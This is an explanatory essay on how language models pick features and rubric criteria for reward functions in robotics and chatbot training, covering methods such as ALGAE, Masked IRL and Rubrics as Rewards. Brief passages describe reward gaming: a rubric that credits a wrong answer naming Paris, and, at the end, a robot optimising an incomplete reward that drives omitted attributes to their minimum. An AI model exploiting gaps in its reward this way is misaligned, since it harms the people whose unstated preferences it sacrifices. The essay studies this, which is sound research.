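# Whose Assumptions Language Models Bring When They Decide Which Features Matter

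## What it means for a language model to say which features matter

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by reinforcement, in which the system tries out some behaviour, receives a numerical score for it, and shifts towards whatever scores well. A reward function calculates that score from a state of the world, an action or a written answer. It cannot take everything into account, so it depends on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation or an answer, such as the distance from a robot's hand to a laptop, or whether an essay cites a source. Engineers or users used to choose these features, but developers have begun to ask large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, which ones belong in the reward. A model that makes this choice brings in assumptions about what people care about.

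In robotics the reward is often a weighted sum. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper on correcting robots through language, uses the standard form:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₙφₙ(τ)

Here τ is the path the robot takes, φⱼ(τ) is the value of feature j summed along that path, and θⱼ is the weight on that feature. The robot seeks more of a feature with a positive weight and less of one with a negative weight. While the reward stays fixed, giving a feature a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving it off the list. The two differ once the robot starts to learn, because new data can move a feature's weight away from zero only if the feature is on the list.

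### Where a reward function comes from

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that even experts make mistakes when they write reward functions by hand. In their example of a robot that waters plants, a good reward has to include the height of the watering can above the pot, which a user may well not think to mention.

The alternative is to learn the reward from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain examples of how a person acts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to how economists infer preferences from choices. Researchers often assume that the person acts well but imperfectly. Under this assumption, the probability of a path τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's reward,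 so good paths are likely and bad ones are rare but possible. An algorithm then searches for the weights that make the person's demonstrations most probable.

People mostly give feedback on chatbots by reading two answers and picking the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as the basis of the usual training method. The scoring function is a reward model, a term that covers any reward function developers learn from human demonstrations, ratings or comparisons.

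A newer method uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge (usually another language model) scores an answer. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), which multiplies the score of answer y to prompt x on each criterion cₖ by that criterion's weight wₖ, then adds the results. This is the robot's weighted sum with criteria in place of features. Shan and Shao find signs of the practice in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all of them Chinese models, though the documentation is often partial. For chat and role-play, GLM-5's developers score expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues, among other criteria, all of which a person or a model had to choose.

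### Why demonstrations do not settle what matters

This matters because the data usually don't show which features people care about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. The demonstrated path bends. The demonstrator may have wanted the mug close to the person, away from the laptop, or both, or may just like curved paths.

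The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that during the demonstrations the laptop sits at the person's elbow, so that on every path open to the robot the two distances differ only by a constant: φ₂ = φ₁ + c. Then

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)φ₁ + θ₂c.

The last term is the same for every path, so it doesn't affect comparisons between paths. The demonstrations therefore give information only about the sum θ₁ + θ₂, not about how it divides between the two weights. A reward that counts only the laptop, one that counts only the person, and one that splits the weight evenly all fit the demonstrations equally well, but they recommend different paths once someone moves the laptop.

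More demonstrations in the same room would not help, but demonstrations in a second room might. Skalse and Abate treat the ambiguity as a basic property of the problem. Ng and Russell acknowledged it in the 2000 paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, and later work cited by Skalse and Abate reduced it by combining several environments. Preference comparisons are ambiguous too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference label records which answer won but not which dimensions decided it. Hwang and colleagues say that one comparison provides at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward this way often takes thousands of comparisons.

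So before anyone looks at the data, someone or something has to judge which features are likely to matter. This judgement is a relevance prior, and people bring one to every task. Peng and colleagues propose taking it from a language model. They argue that human text carries human experience, and that these models have "strong common-sense priors over salient task features". Their simulated experiments could not show whose common sense this is, because the researchers themselves had decided in advance which features the model was supposed to find.

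Users asked to list the features that matter to them may leave out important ones. In the first study in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), 62 MBA students wrote down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, then ticked the items they considered relevant on a master list of 28. On average they wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, including 7.6 they had not thought of themselves. The students probably ticked some items without much thought, but 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. People, like models, can therefore produce incomplete lists, and a good list from a model could even remind users of features they had forgotten. A person's failure to mention a feature is also only weak evidence that the person does not care about it.

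### An invented example: serving a meal

In an invented example, a robot carries plates from a kitchen to a table of guests. The developer asks a language model which features matter in serving a meal, and the model lists a short route, no spills and quiet movement. One household agrees with the list and would add nothing. Another agrees that all three features matter but cares most that the eldest guest is served first. Serving order is not on the list, so it is an omitted feature, one that matters to the person but is absent from the reward function.

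The households are fictional, the custom is real. In Ethiopia, according to Evason, in *Ethiopian Culture*, hosts serve people in order of age or status, and pour each round of coffee for the eldest first. (Plenty of families elsewhere do likewise, and presumably some Ethiopian families do not.)

The second household could easily miss the omission for a while. If the grandmother happens to sit nearest the kitchen door, taking the shortest route means serving her first, so the problem won't show until she changes chairs.

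Besides omissions, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* covers lists that include irrelevant features and lists with a feature at the wrong level of generality, such as "laptop" when the user means anything electronic. If the model in the example had proposed "adults before children", its list would have accounted for order but still not included this household's rule.

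### A yes or no, a weight, a sentence

A model can deliver its judgement of relevance in three forms, and they leave different things open.

In the simplest form, the model answers yes or no for each feature. Hwang and colleagues describe the scene around their robot arm with 19 numbers that give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and the person. A language model reads the instruction and returns a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros for the rest. Such a mask is easy to check, but it can't show how much each feature matters. In the meal example, a spill and a squeaking wheel would both get a one.

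Adding an importance weight to a feature shows how much it counts compared with the others. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and label each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). In one version of the method, the researchers assigned numbers to these labels by hand (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9), so the final weights reflected both the model's judgement and their own. Weights also allow a less obvious mismatch. A model might list serving order but mark it Optional, which for the second household would be only slightly better than leaving it out.

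In ordinary speech, people say that a feature matters and how much it matters at the same time. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" conveys both that the laptop matters and that it matters more than the robot had allowed for. The 2026 paper on representation editing uses such a remark only to identify that the laptop matters, and uses demonstrations to determine its weight.

The third form, the written criterion, is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the model writes "Guests receive their food promptly and courteously." Whether that includes serving the eldest first depends on the person or system that later applies the criterion, so this judge decides part of what is relevant. Shan and Shao give "respectfulness" as a term whose meaning shifts with language and setting, for example with the honorific registers of Japanese and Korean. They also cite work in which language-model judges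 agreed only weakly with themselves across languages (a kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

### Relevance and opinion

Judging that a feature matters is different from judging which value of it is better. Two people can agree that a robot's distance to the table is relevant and want the robot to do opposite things. *Masked IRL* simulates users who give each of five features, such as the distance to the table and the angle of the mug, a weight of +1 (more is better), −1 (less is better) or 0 (irrelevant). Excluding the user who cares about nothing, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences but only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of relevant features. Knowing which features matter therefore leaves two possible preferences if only one does, and 32 if all five do.

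A language model may well answer yes when asked whether the eldest guest should eat first in a home that honours age. The same model can leave serving order off its list of relevant features when nobody has mentioned it. A survey question names the feature for the respondent, while a relevance judgement concerns which features come up without that help. A model could therefore match a group's opinions on every item of a questionnaire and still overlook what the group would have put first.

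Much of the evidence on bias in language models concerns opinions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) observes that studies of the values in these models often rely on surveys designed for people. In a well-known result based on American opinion polls, summarised in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models tuned on human feedback lean towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. This evidence makes it plausible that models have a similar slant in what they treat as relevant, but does not show that they do.

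Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, argue that an answer can mention both sides of a dispute and still favour one through the space and prominence it gives each argument. They put 28 contested questions to eight models, shortened the answers to as few as 50 words, and recorded which arguments remained. Even with 1,000 words available, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the main arguments on a professional debater's reference list. The arguments the models emphasised leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones. Shortening the answers is a fair test of which arguments a model prioritises, although the results mix emphasis with opinion because each argument belongs to a political side.

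Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took the technique from work on summaries. In that work, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what models treat as important with what human readers do. The models' choices of what to keep in their summaries were very stable from run to run. However, when the models were asked to rate importance directly, their ratings were closer to the human ratings than their summaries were. The features a model lists when a developer asks may therefore differ from the ones it prioritizes in practice.

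### Whose list

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Bias to Positionality* that "biased" always means biased relative to some standard, which is often left unstated. They cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. They prefer to ask what position a model's answers come from, because open-ended conversation supplies no standard. A standard is easier to set for a reward function, because we can say whom the robot serves. It can be a reference panel, a named group of people whose judgements of relevance we compare with the model's. In the meal example, the list is complete by the first household's standard but omits what matters most to the second.

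The robotics paper *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that language models' common sense works for widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". But whether a preference is counterintuitive depends on who is judging, and the second household sees nothing odd about serving the eldest first. The paper's user study could not address this, because all 12 participants worked towards preferences that the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Shan and Shao raise the same worry about rubrics, which can pass for objective standards and conceal "whose values dominate".

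When a model's list of relevant features fits some people better than others, does the list reflect the assumptions of a profession, a culture, a demographic group, or no human group at all? How could we tell, given that a match in opinions does not establish a match in which features are considered relevant? And does it matter whose list it is once data arrive, or would a few evenings of demonstrations from the second household be enough to correct the robot's behavior?

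## How a model's relevance judgement becomes part of a reward

How a method uses a language model's list of relevant features partly determines how far a household's demonstrations can correct that list. Some methods delete the features the model labels irrelevant. Others keep those features but penalize their use, or let the model add features without removing any. In all of these methods, the people who write the prompt partly determine the model's answer.

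### A threshold on each variable

An early version of the idea came from prediction, not robotics. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, wanted to discard useless columns from a dataset before fitting a predictor to it. They gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, a description of the task and a few variables that they had already marked as important or unimportant, with reasons. Then came the name and description of a new variable, and the model had to continue with Y or N. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers could use the strength of the answer as well as the answer itself:

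score = log p(Y) − log p(N)

The method keeps a variable only if its score exceeds a threshold τ. A score of 0 means Y and N are equally likely, and a score of 2 means Y is about seven times as likely as N. Raising τ shortens the list of kept variables, so whoever sets τ also helps decide which variables count as relevant.

To test the method, the researchers mixed columns from unrelated datasets. When they added census data to measurements of breast tumours, a classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1%, and filtering the columns with GPT-3 brought it back to 89.4%. The filter let through a few census columns, including age and gender. This was a sensible mistake, because both matter for breast cancer in general, though here they came from a dataset about income. The researchers gave GPT-3 only names and descriptions, not the data, so its answers were strictly a relevance prior.

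A harder test used census records from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 kept 59 of 281 variables. Using those 59 instead of all 281 raised the accuracy of a random forest classifier from 74% to 83%, but that of a logistic regression classifier only from 94% to 95%. Lasso, a standard technique that selects variables from the data alone, also reached 95% with logistic regression.

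A model's judgement about which features matter can be checked against recorded outcomes in a prediction task, but not when the judgement becomes part of a reward. The dataset records commute times, so anyone can test whether a variable helps predict them. Whether serving order matters depends on the household, so no column in any dataset records it.

Choi and colleagues also put the model's judgement directly into a reward. A simulated robot had to cross a small grid to a goal, and the original reward did not penalise stepping into water. The researchers told GPT-3 that the robot was not waterproof and had it label positions at various distances from the water as good, neutral or bad. They then changed the reward r for taking action a in state s to

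r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + p(good) − p(bad).

The added term was −1 in the water, −0.3 next to it, and 0.6 and 0.95 further away. The robot found the best route with or without this term, but it entered the water about 2,900 times during training with the term and about 8,300 times without it. The researchers had already chosen distance from water as the feature to describe, so the model judged only which distances were good. They warn that biases in a language model can carry over into systems built on it, and they ask developers to screen its answers about sensitive attributes.

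### One missing feature at a time

Peng and colleagues had the model propose the features themselves. Their 2024 method, ALGAE, uses the linear reward

R(s) = θ·φ(s),

which is the previous section's weighted sum for a single state s, with the feature values collected in φ(s) and the weights in θ. Both θ and φ are unknown at the start. Ideally an algorithm would search for the most probable combination of the two, given the demonstrations, but nobody can search through every conceivable feature. ALGAE therefore alternates between them:

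1. The robot computes the best path under its current reward.
2. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, receives this path, a person's demonstration, and a description of the task and the scene. It names the one feature that best explains the difference between the two paths.
3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates this feature from the recorded positions, and the program adds the feature to φ.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning refits the weights θ. If the robot's new best path is still too far from the demonstration, the loop starts again.

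The prompt includes the robot's own path because a language model can interpret a path more easily than a list of weights. If the robot carries coffee straight over a laptop and the person goes around it, distance to the laptop is an obvious candidate feature. GPT-4o's answer only adds that feature to the list of relevant ones. The demonstrations then determine the size and sign of its weight.

When the researchers gave the model only the task and the scene and asked for all the features at once, it listed many irrelevant ones. They scored each method by the path it produced, with 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst. In the laptop task with a new destination, ALGAE, which asks for one feature at a time, scored 0.90. Asking for all the features at once scored 0.53, and letting the model choose the weights too scored 0.63. When the relevant feature was distance to a person, ALGAE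 scored 0.66, about the same as the version with model-chosen weights, which scored 0.67. In tests with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the model-only version included the robot's position relative to every object in a cluttered room.

A model's list of relevant features therefore depends partly on the prompt. The prompt for the robot arm required GPT-4o to base its answer on visible objects and to name something that code could compute from the robot's position, such as the distance to a book. In the meal example, serving the eldest guest first would have met neither requirement, because it depends on the guests' ages and the order of events. Even a model that fully understood the custom could not have proposed it while following these instructions.

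Someone also has to decide when the list of features is complete. In the simulations, a program decided this by comparing the robot's path with the demonstration, using the true features, which the researchers had specified in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation and suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. They also say that ALGAE works only where the language model's prior "agrees with the desired behavior".

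### Hard and soft masks

Masked IRL (Hwang and colleagues, November 2025) starts from the 19 numbers that describe the scene and uses the language model to narrow them down. The researchers prompt GPT-4o to go through the numbers in turn, explain whether the robot needs to pay attention to each, and return the relevance mask in a set format. The prompt also contains some of their own judgement, for example that distance to a bulky object such as a person should be measured horizontally.

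The simplest way to use the mask is to multiply each number by its one or zero before the reward function receives it. This is hard masking, and it removes the zeroed numbers completely. Soft masking leaves the numbers in place and adds a penalty during training:

L_mask(θ) = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here r(s | ℓ) is the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j. The sums run over the states on a path and the 19 numbers, and E averages over the training examples. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for every number the model marked as relevant, so the loss measures only how much the reward changes when an irrelevant number changes. The full training objective is

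L_IRL(θ) + λ · L_mask(θ),

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets how much the mask counts against them. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and to 1 on a real robot.

The reward function in Masked IRL is a neural network, but a simpler case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the reward were a weighted sum of the 19 numbers. Adding an amount ε to number j would then change the reward by θⱼε. Since ε averages ½, the expected penalty in each state would be

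½ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |θⱼ|.

A zero in the mask therefore penalizes the weight on that number. The weight can stay nonzero if it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty, and otherwise it shrinks to zero. As λ grows, the penalty increases and soft masking approaches hard masking.

The distinction matters because the model's masks contain mistakes. With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every relevant number, but about one in five of the numbers it marked were irrelevant (a precision of 0.79). With deliberately vague instructions such as "Stay away", precision fell to 0.53 and the model missed 9% of the relevant numbers. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the table". This raised precision to 0.71, but the share of relevant numbers missed was no lower, at 12%.

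The researchers mainly compared Masked IRL with a method that receives the same instructions but no mask, checking how often each learned reward scored the better of two unseen paths higher. Masked IRL did up to 15% better while using up to 4.7 times less data, and it did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. Hard masking also worked well when the researchers supplied perfect masks. It did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, presumably because the extra data could not restore what the masks had removed.

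### What the robot tests can show

These are good results for the algorithm, but as with ALGAE, they provide little evidence about whose view of relevance the language model supplied, because the researchers chose the features behind the "true" preferences. In Masked IRL, all 242 simulated users had rewards built from the same five features: the mug's distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and its angle.

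Suppose a language model proposes a sixth feature, such as whether the robot's arm blocks the person's view of the screen. Every simulated user gives this feature a weight of zero, because it isn't one of the five. Including it in the reward could not improve the test result and might reduce accuracy, even if most real people would care about it. If the researchers and the model both overlook a feature, the omission does not affect the test result. Success in this test shows that the model's judgement agrees with the designers'. The result would be the same whether the model's assumptions were shared by nearly everyone or mainly by people who build robots.

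The instructions make the test even easier. A program generated them from the same five features, so an instruction about the laptop used the word "laptop". By marking every relevant number, GPT-4o showed that it could connect that word to the laptop's coordinates, but it never had to think of the laptop unprompted. ALGAE's tests were harder because the model had to name the missing feature itself. Even so, the scene contained only a few objects, and the feature the researchers had left out was the reason the demonstration differed from the robot's path.

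The 242 preferences don't resemble a human population either, and they weren't meant to. The set contains every combination of positive, negative and zero weights once, so it has as many users who want the coffee close to the laptop (81) as users who want it far away. Covering the combinations evenly is useful for testing an algorithm, and researchers need to know what a preference is to measure how well a method recovers it.

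In the real-robot experiment, the researchers still chose which preference each demonstration should show. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, adding realistic imperfections to the paths but not preferences of their own. On these demonstrations, Masked IRL with GPT-4o's masks reduced regret, the true reward lost by following the path that scores highest under the learned reward, by 44.8% compared with the method without masks. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

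Whoever chose the 19 numbers that describe the scene judged what was relevant before the language model did. The numbers include the person's position but not which way the person is facing or how fast anything is moving, so someone who hates having a robot come up fast from behind could not express this with any mask. To find out whose assumptions a model brings, researchers would need to have people choose their own features, and methods for learning features from users already exist.

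### Criteria as a reward

A chatbot's answer has no coordinates to mask, so the language model writes criteria instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each prompt together with a reference answer and asked for a rubric of 7 to 20 items (the finished rubrics averaged 7.5). During training, the chatbot answers the prompt several times and the judge marks each answer against each item. The reward for answer y to prompt x is the weighted sum of the marks, divided by the total weight:

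r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long rubrics don't produce larger rewards than short ones.

One of the researchers' medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. GPT-4o's rubric has seven items. Two are Essential (using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents), three are Important, one is Optional, and one is a Pitfall (failing to warn that correcting the acidity too quickly is risky). With their numbers for these labels, the total weight is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3. An answer that leaves out the warning but meets all the other criteria scores 4.4/5.3, or 0.83.

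GPT-4o had also given each item a number, from 5 for the essential items down to −1 for the pitfall. If we ignore the minus sign, the pitfall makes up 1/23 of the total, about 4%. Under the researchers' conversion it makes up 17%, about four times as much. None of the seven items covers whether the patient's family could understand the answer, so a clear explanation and a confusing one can receive the same reward.

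The training algorithm turns these scores into changes in the chatbot. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in their case, and compares each with the group's average. In the version described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, answer i has the advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Putting the rubric formula into this expression gives

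Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ(cᵢⱼ − c̄ⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is answer i's mark on criterion j and c̄ⱼ is the share of the group that meets the criterion. A criterion affects training only when some answers in the group meet it and others don't. A criterion missing from the rubric never affects it directly, however much the answers differ in that respect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, illustrate this with a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks.

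The choice of criteria may matter more than their weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained chatbots on several versions of their rubrics and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Chatbots trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score (38.8%), but keeping only the Essential items reduced it to 34.9%. The differences are small and the test covers only medicine, but the results suggest that a criterion contributes more to training when it is marked Optional than when it is left out.

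Other researchers have changed the scoring. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains AI systems to research questions and write long answers, the judge can give half marks. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from the other criteria and from a correct final answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula in which undesirable properties have negative weights and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. The most successful version in *Rubrics as Rewards* had no explicit sum. Instead, the judge read the whole rubric with its importance labels and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge's own weighting of the criteria, which no formula records, then becomes part of the reward.

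### Who writes the criteria

DeepSeek is among the companies that train their models with rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company used fixed rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks, but for general tasks it used a reward model "where each prompt has its own rubrics". *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not specify who wrote the rubrics. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, reports that the next model, DeepSeek-V4, was trained with a similar reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and that this reduces the need for human annotation. These accounts, like the other technical reports that Shan and Shao cite, show that companies use rubrics but not how much of a model's behaviour comes from them.

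Language models write so many of the criteria because using them costs less than paying people to write them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Developers can produce lists of similar length with a language model without recruiting anyone. The survey also describes Rubicon, a training system with a library of more than 10,000 criteria.

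Research papers tend to be more specific about who or what wrote the criteria. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a prompt and seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria and weights stay fixed throughout training, so any criterion the model leaves out at the start is never added.

Some teams combine criteria from several models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria independently, which are then merged into one checklist. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements in long answers, merges lists from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers chose this pair after a trial on 75 questions, in which the two models' lists covered the content of answers by a range of other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and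 Gemini. Merging lists can catch points that one model overlooks. But a trial that judges completeness against models' answers cannot detect a point that a human reader would want if all the models leave it out.

One model's criteria can also become another's training data. *Writer-R1* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, used 19,000 rubrics from the Chinese model Qwen3-32B to train a much smaller model, RubricGen-4B, which writes rubrics for new requests. Qwen's assumptions about what matters in a piece of writing can therefore shape the training of systems whose developers never used Qwen.

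Shan and Shao describe this in terms of probability, treating a general set of principles as a prior P(R) over possible rubrics R, and the rubric for a particular prompt x as an instance of P(R | x). Some systems state the prior openly. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers according to written principles, has a document that anyone can read and dispute. But in a table of 19 training methods, Shan and Shao list the prior as "implicit" for eight, including *Rubrics as Rewards*. These eight have no such document, so a critic would have to infer the model's assumptions from the rubrics it writes.

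## When data correct a wrong relevance judgement and when they cannot

A few evenings of demonstrations can correct the meal-serving robot if serving order is a feature it can learn about and the demonstrations distinguish "eldest first" from "shortest route". If either condition fails, more data of the same kind will not help.

### The cost of one omitted feature

Suppose the second household's true score for a meal is

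y = x₁ + x₂,

where x₁ is how short the robot's route is and x₂ is how early it serves the eldest guest. Across meals, both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The eldest usually sits nearest the kitchen door, so the two have a correlation of 0.8. The household rates many meals, and a developer fits the ratings by least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error. The language model left serving order off its list, so the developer can fit only θ₁x₁. The best weight is

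θ₁ = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The route gets credit for its own value and for most of the value of serving order. The remaining error is y − 1.8x₁ = x₂ − 0.8x₁, which has a variance of

1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The ratings have a variance of 3.6, so the incomplete reward explains 90% of it. A developer who saw such a close fit would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Then the family rearranges the table, and the eldest guest's seat is no longer related to the distance to the door. The correlation falls to 0 while the robot keeps its weight of 1.8, so the error variance rises to 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. The robot's reward now explains only 18% of the variance in the ratings. Suppose the route for one meal is one standard deviation shorter than average, but the eldest eats 1.5 standard deviations later than average. The household scores the meal −0.5, worse than an ordinary meal,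 while the robot scores it +1.8.

Ratings from the rearranged table would help a little by lowering the weight on the route to its correct value of 1 and the error variance to 1. The variance would fall no further because the remaining error is x₂ itself. If serving order had been on the list, the original ratings would have been enough to fit both weights, and moving the chairs would have done no harm.

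The first household, which doesn't care about serving order, loses nothing. Its score is x₁, the fitted weight is 1, and the error is 0 in both seating arrangements. Adding x₂ to the list could even make the estimate slightly worse. If the household's ratings are noisy, the addition multiplies the variance of the estimated weight on the route by 1/(1 − 0.8²), so the household would need about 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision.

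### Relevance as a hypothesis

Instead of putting serving order on the list or leaving it off, a developer could give a probability to the hypothesis that it matters and let the demonstrations change that probability. By Bayes' rule, if the demonstrations are independent,

odds after n demonstrations = prior odds × Kⁿ,

where K is how many times as likely each demonstration is if serving order matters as if it does not. Let K be 1.5. A prior probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, and the hypothesis passes even odds after 8 demonstrations, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. A prior of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, which takes 18 demonstrations. Making the prior fifty times smaller costs only ten more dinners. A prior of zero stays at zero however many dinners follow.

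A prior therefore works like evidence that came in before the real data. At K = 1.5, a prior of 0.05 is equivalent to about 7 earlier demonstrations against the hypothesis, and 0.001 to about 17. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, use the same idea to combine a language model's probabilities with counts from data. If the model gives outcome i the probability qᵢ and the data contain cᵢ cases of it, the combined estimate is

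pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σⱼcⱼ).

The model's judgement counts as α virtual observations, of which αqᵢ are cases of outcome i. Suppose a model puts the chance that a meal in this home starts with the eldest at 5%, and α is 20. The judgement then counts as one imaginary meal that started with the eldest and 19 that did not. If every real meal starts with the eldest, the estimate passes 50% after 19 meals, or after 91 if α is 100.

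Nafar and colleagues tested this on 80 published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Starting from a language model's probabilities gave better estimates than starting from equal ones. The researchers took the diagrams as given, so someone had already decided which variables were relevant to which. Counting cases can correct only the numbers in the tables, so a variable missing from the diagram would stay missing.

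K depends on the seating. If the eldest always sits nearest the door, both hypotheses predict the same path, K is 1, and the odds never change. If the hypotheses predict the same path on most evenings, K might be 1.05, and it would then take 61 demonstrations to raise a prior of 0.05 above 0.5. The robot would learn more from one evening with the grandmother's chair moved than from repeats of the usual dinner.

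### Masks and repeated proposals

A hard mask gives every feature it removes a prior of zero, which would explain why hard masking did poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks.

Under a soft mask, data can restore the feature, but the amount of data matters less than its variety. Suppose the mask wrongly marks serving order as irrelevant. In the meal example, the program would minimise the average squared error plus a penalty of (λ/2)|θ₂|, where λ sets the strength of the mask. With the best θ₁ for each θ₂, this comes to

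0.36(1 − θ₂)² + (λ/2)|θ₂|.

The minimum is at θ₂ = 1 − λ/1.44, so a λ of 1.44 or more pushes the weight on serving order to zero, just as a hard mask would. If the demonstrations come from the rearranged table, 0.36 becomes 1, the minimum moves to 1 − λ/4, and the same λ of 1.44 leaves a weight of 0.64. (The λ in Masked IRL belongs to a different loss, so its values aren't comparable.)

These formulas don't include the number of meals, because both the error and the penalty are averages per meal. A Bayesian prior counts only once, so its influence fades as data accumulate. To make a soft mask behave the same way, a developer has to reduce λ as more demonstrations come in.

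ALGAE, which has a language model propose one missing feature at a time, has an advantage over both kinds of mask because a difference between the robot's best path and the demonstration signals that something is missing, even if nobody knows what. Peng and colleagues tried this with two features missing at once, such as the distance to a laptop and the angle of the mug, and the robot's reward improved over successive rounds. ALGAE also gives the model a list of the features already found and has it propose a different one, so a wrong first guess can lead to a better second one.

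But ALGAE can add only features that the model names and that the prompt allows, which would have ruled out serving order. The search can also end too early, because the loop stops when the robot's path matches the demonstration, as it does while the grandmother sits by the door. If she always sits by the window, distance to the window could explain the demonstrations just as well as her age. The experiments with the robot Spot used three demonstrations per task, too few to rule out many coincidences of this kind.

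### What happens when the robot optimises an incomplete reward

In the calculation above, the family changed the seating. A robot that maximises an incomplete reward can cause a similar change itself by giving up an omitted feature whenever that gains it a little more of a listed one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how far this can go under certain assumptions. A person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so every improvement uses up some of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot continues until its reward is as high as possible.

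Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute and get a higher reward, so it would not yet have settled.

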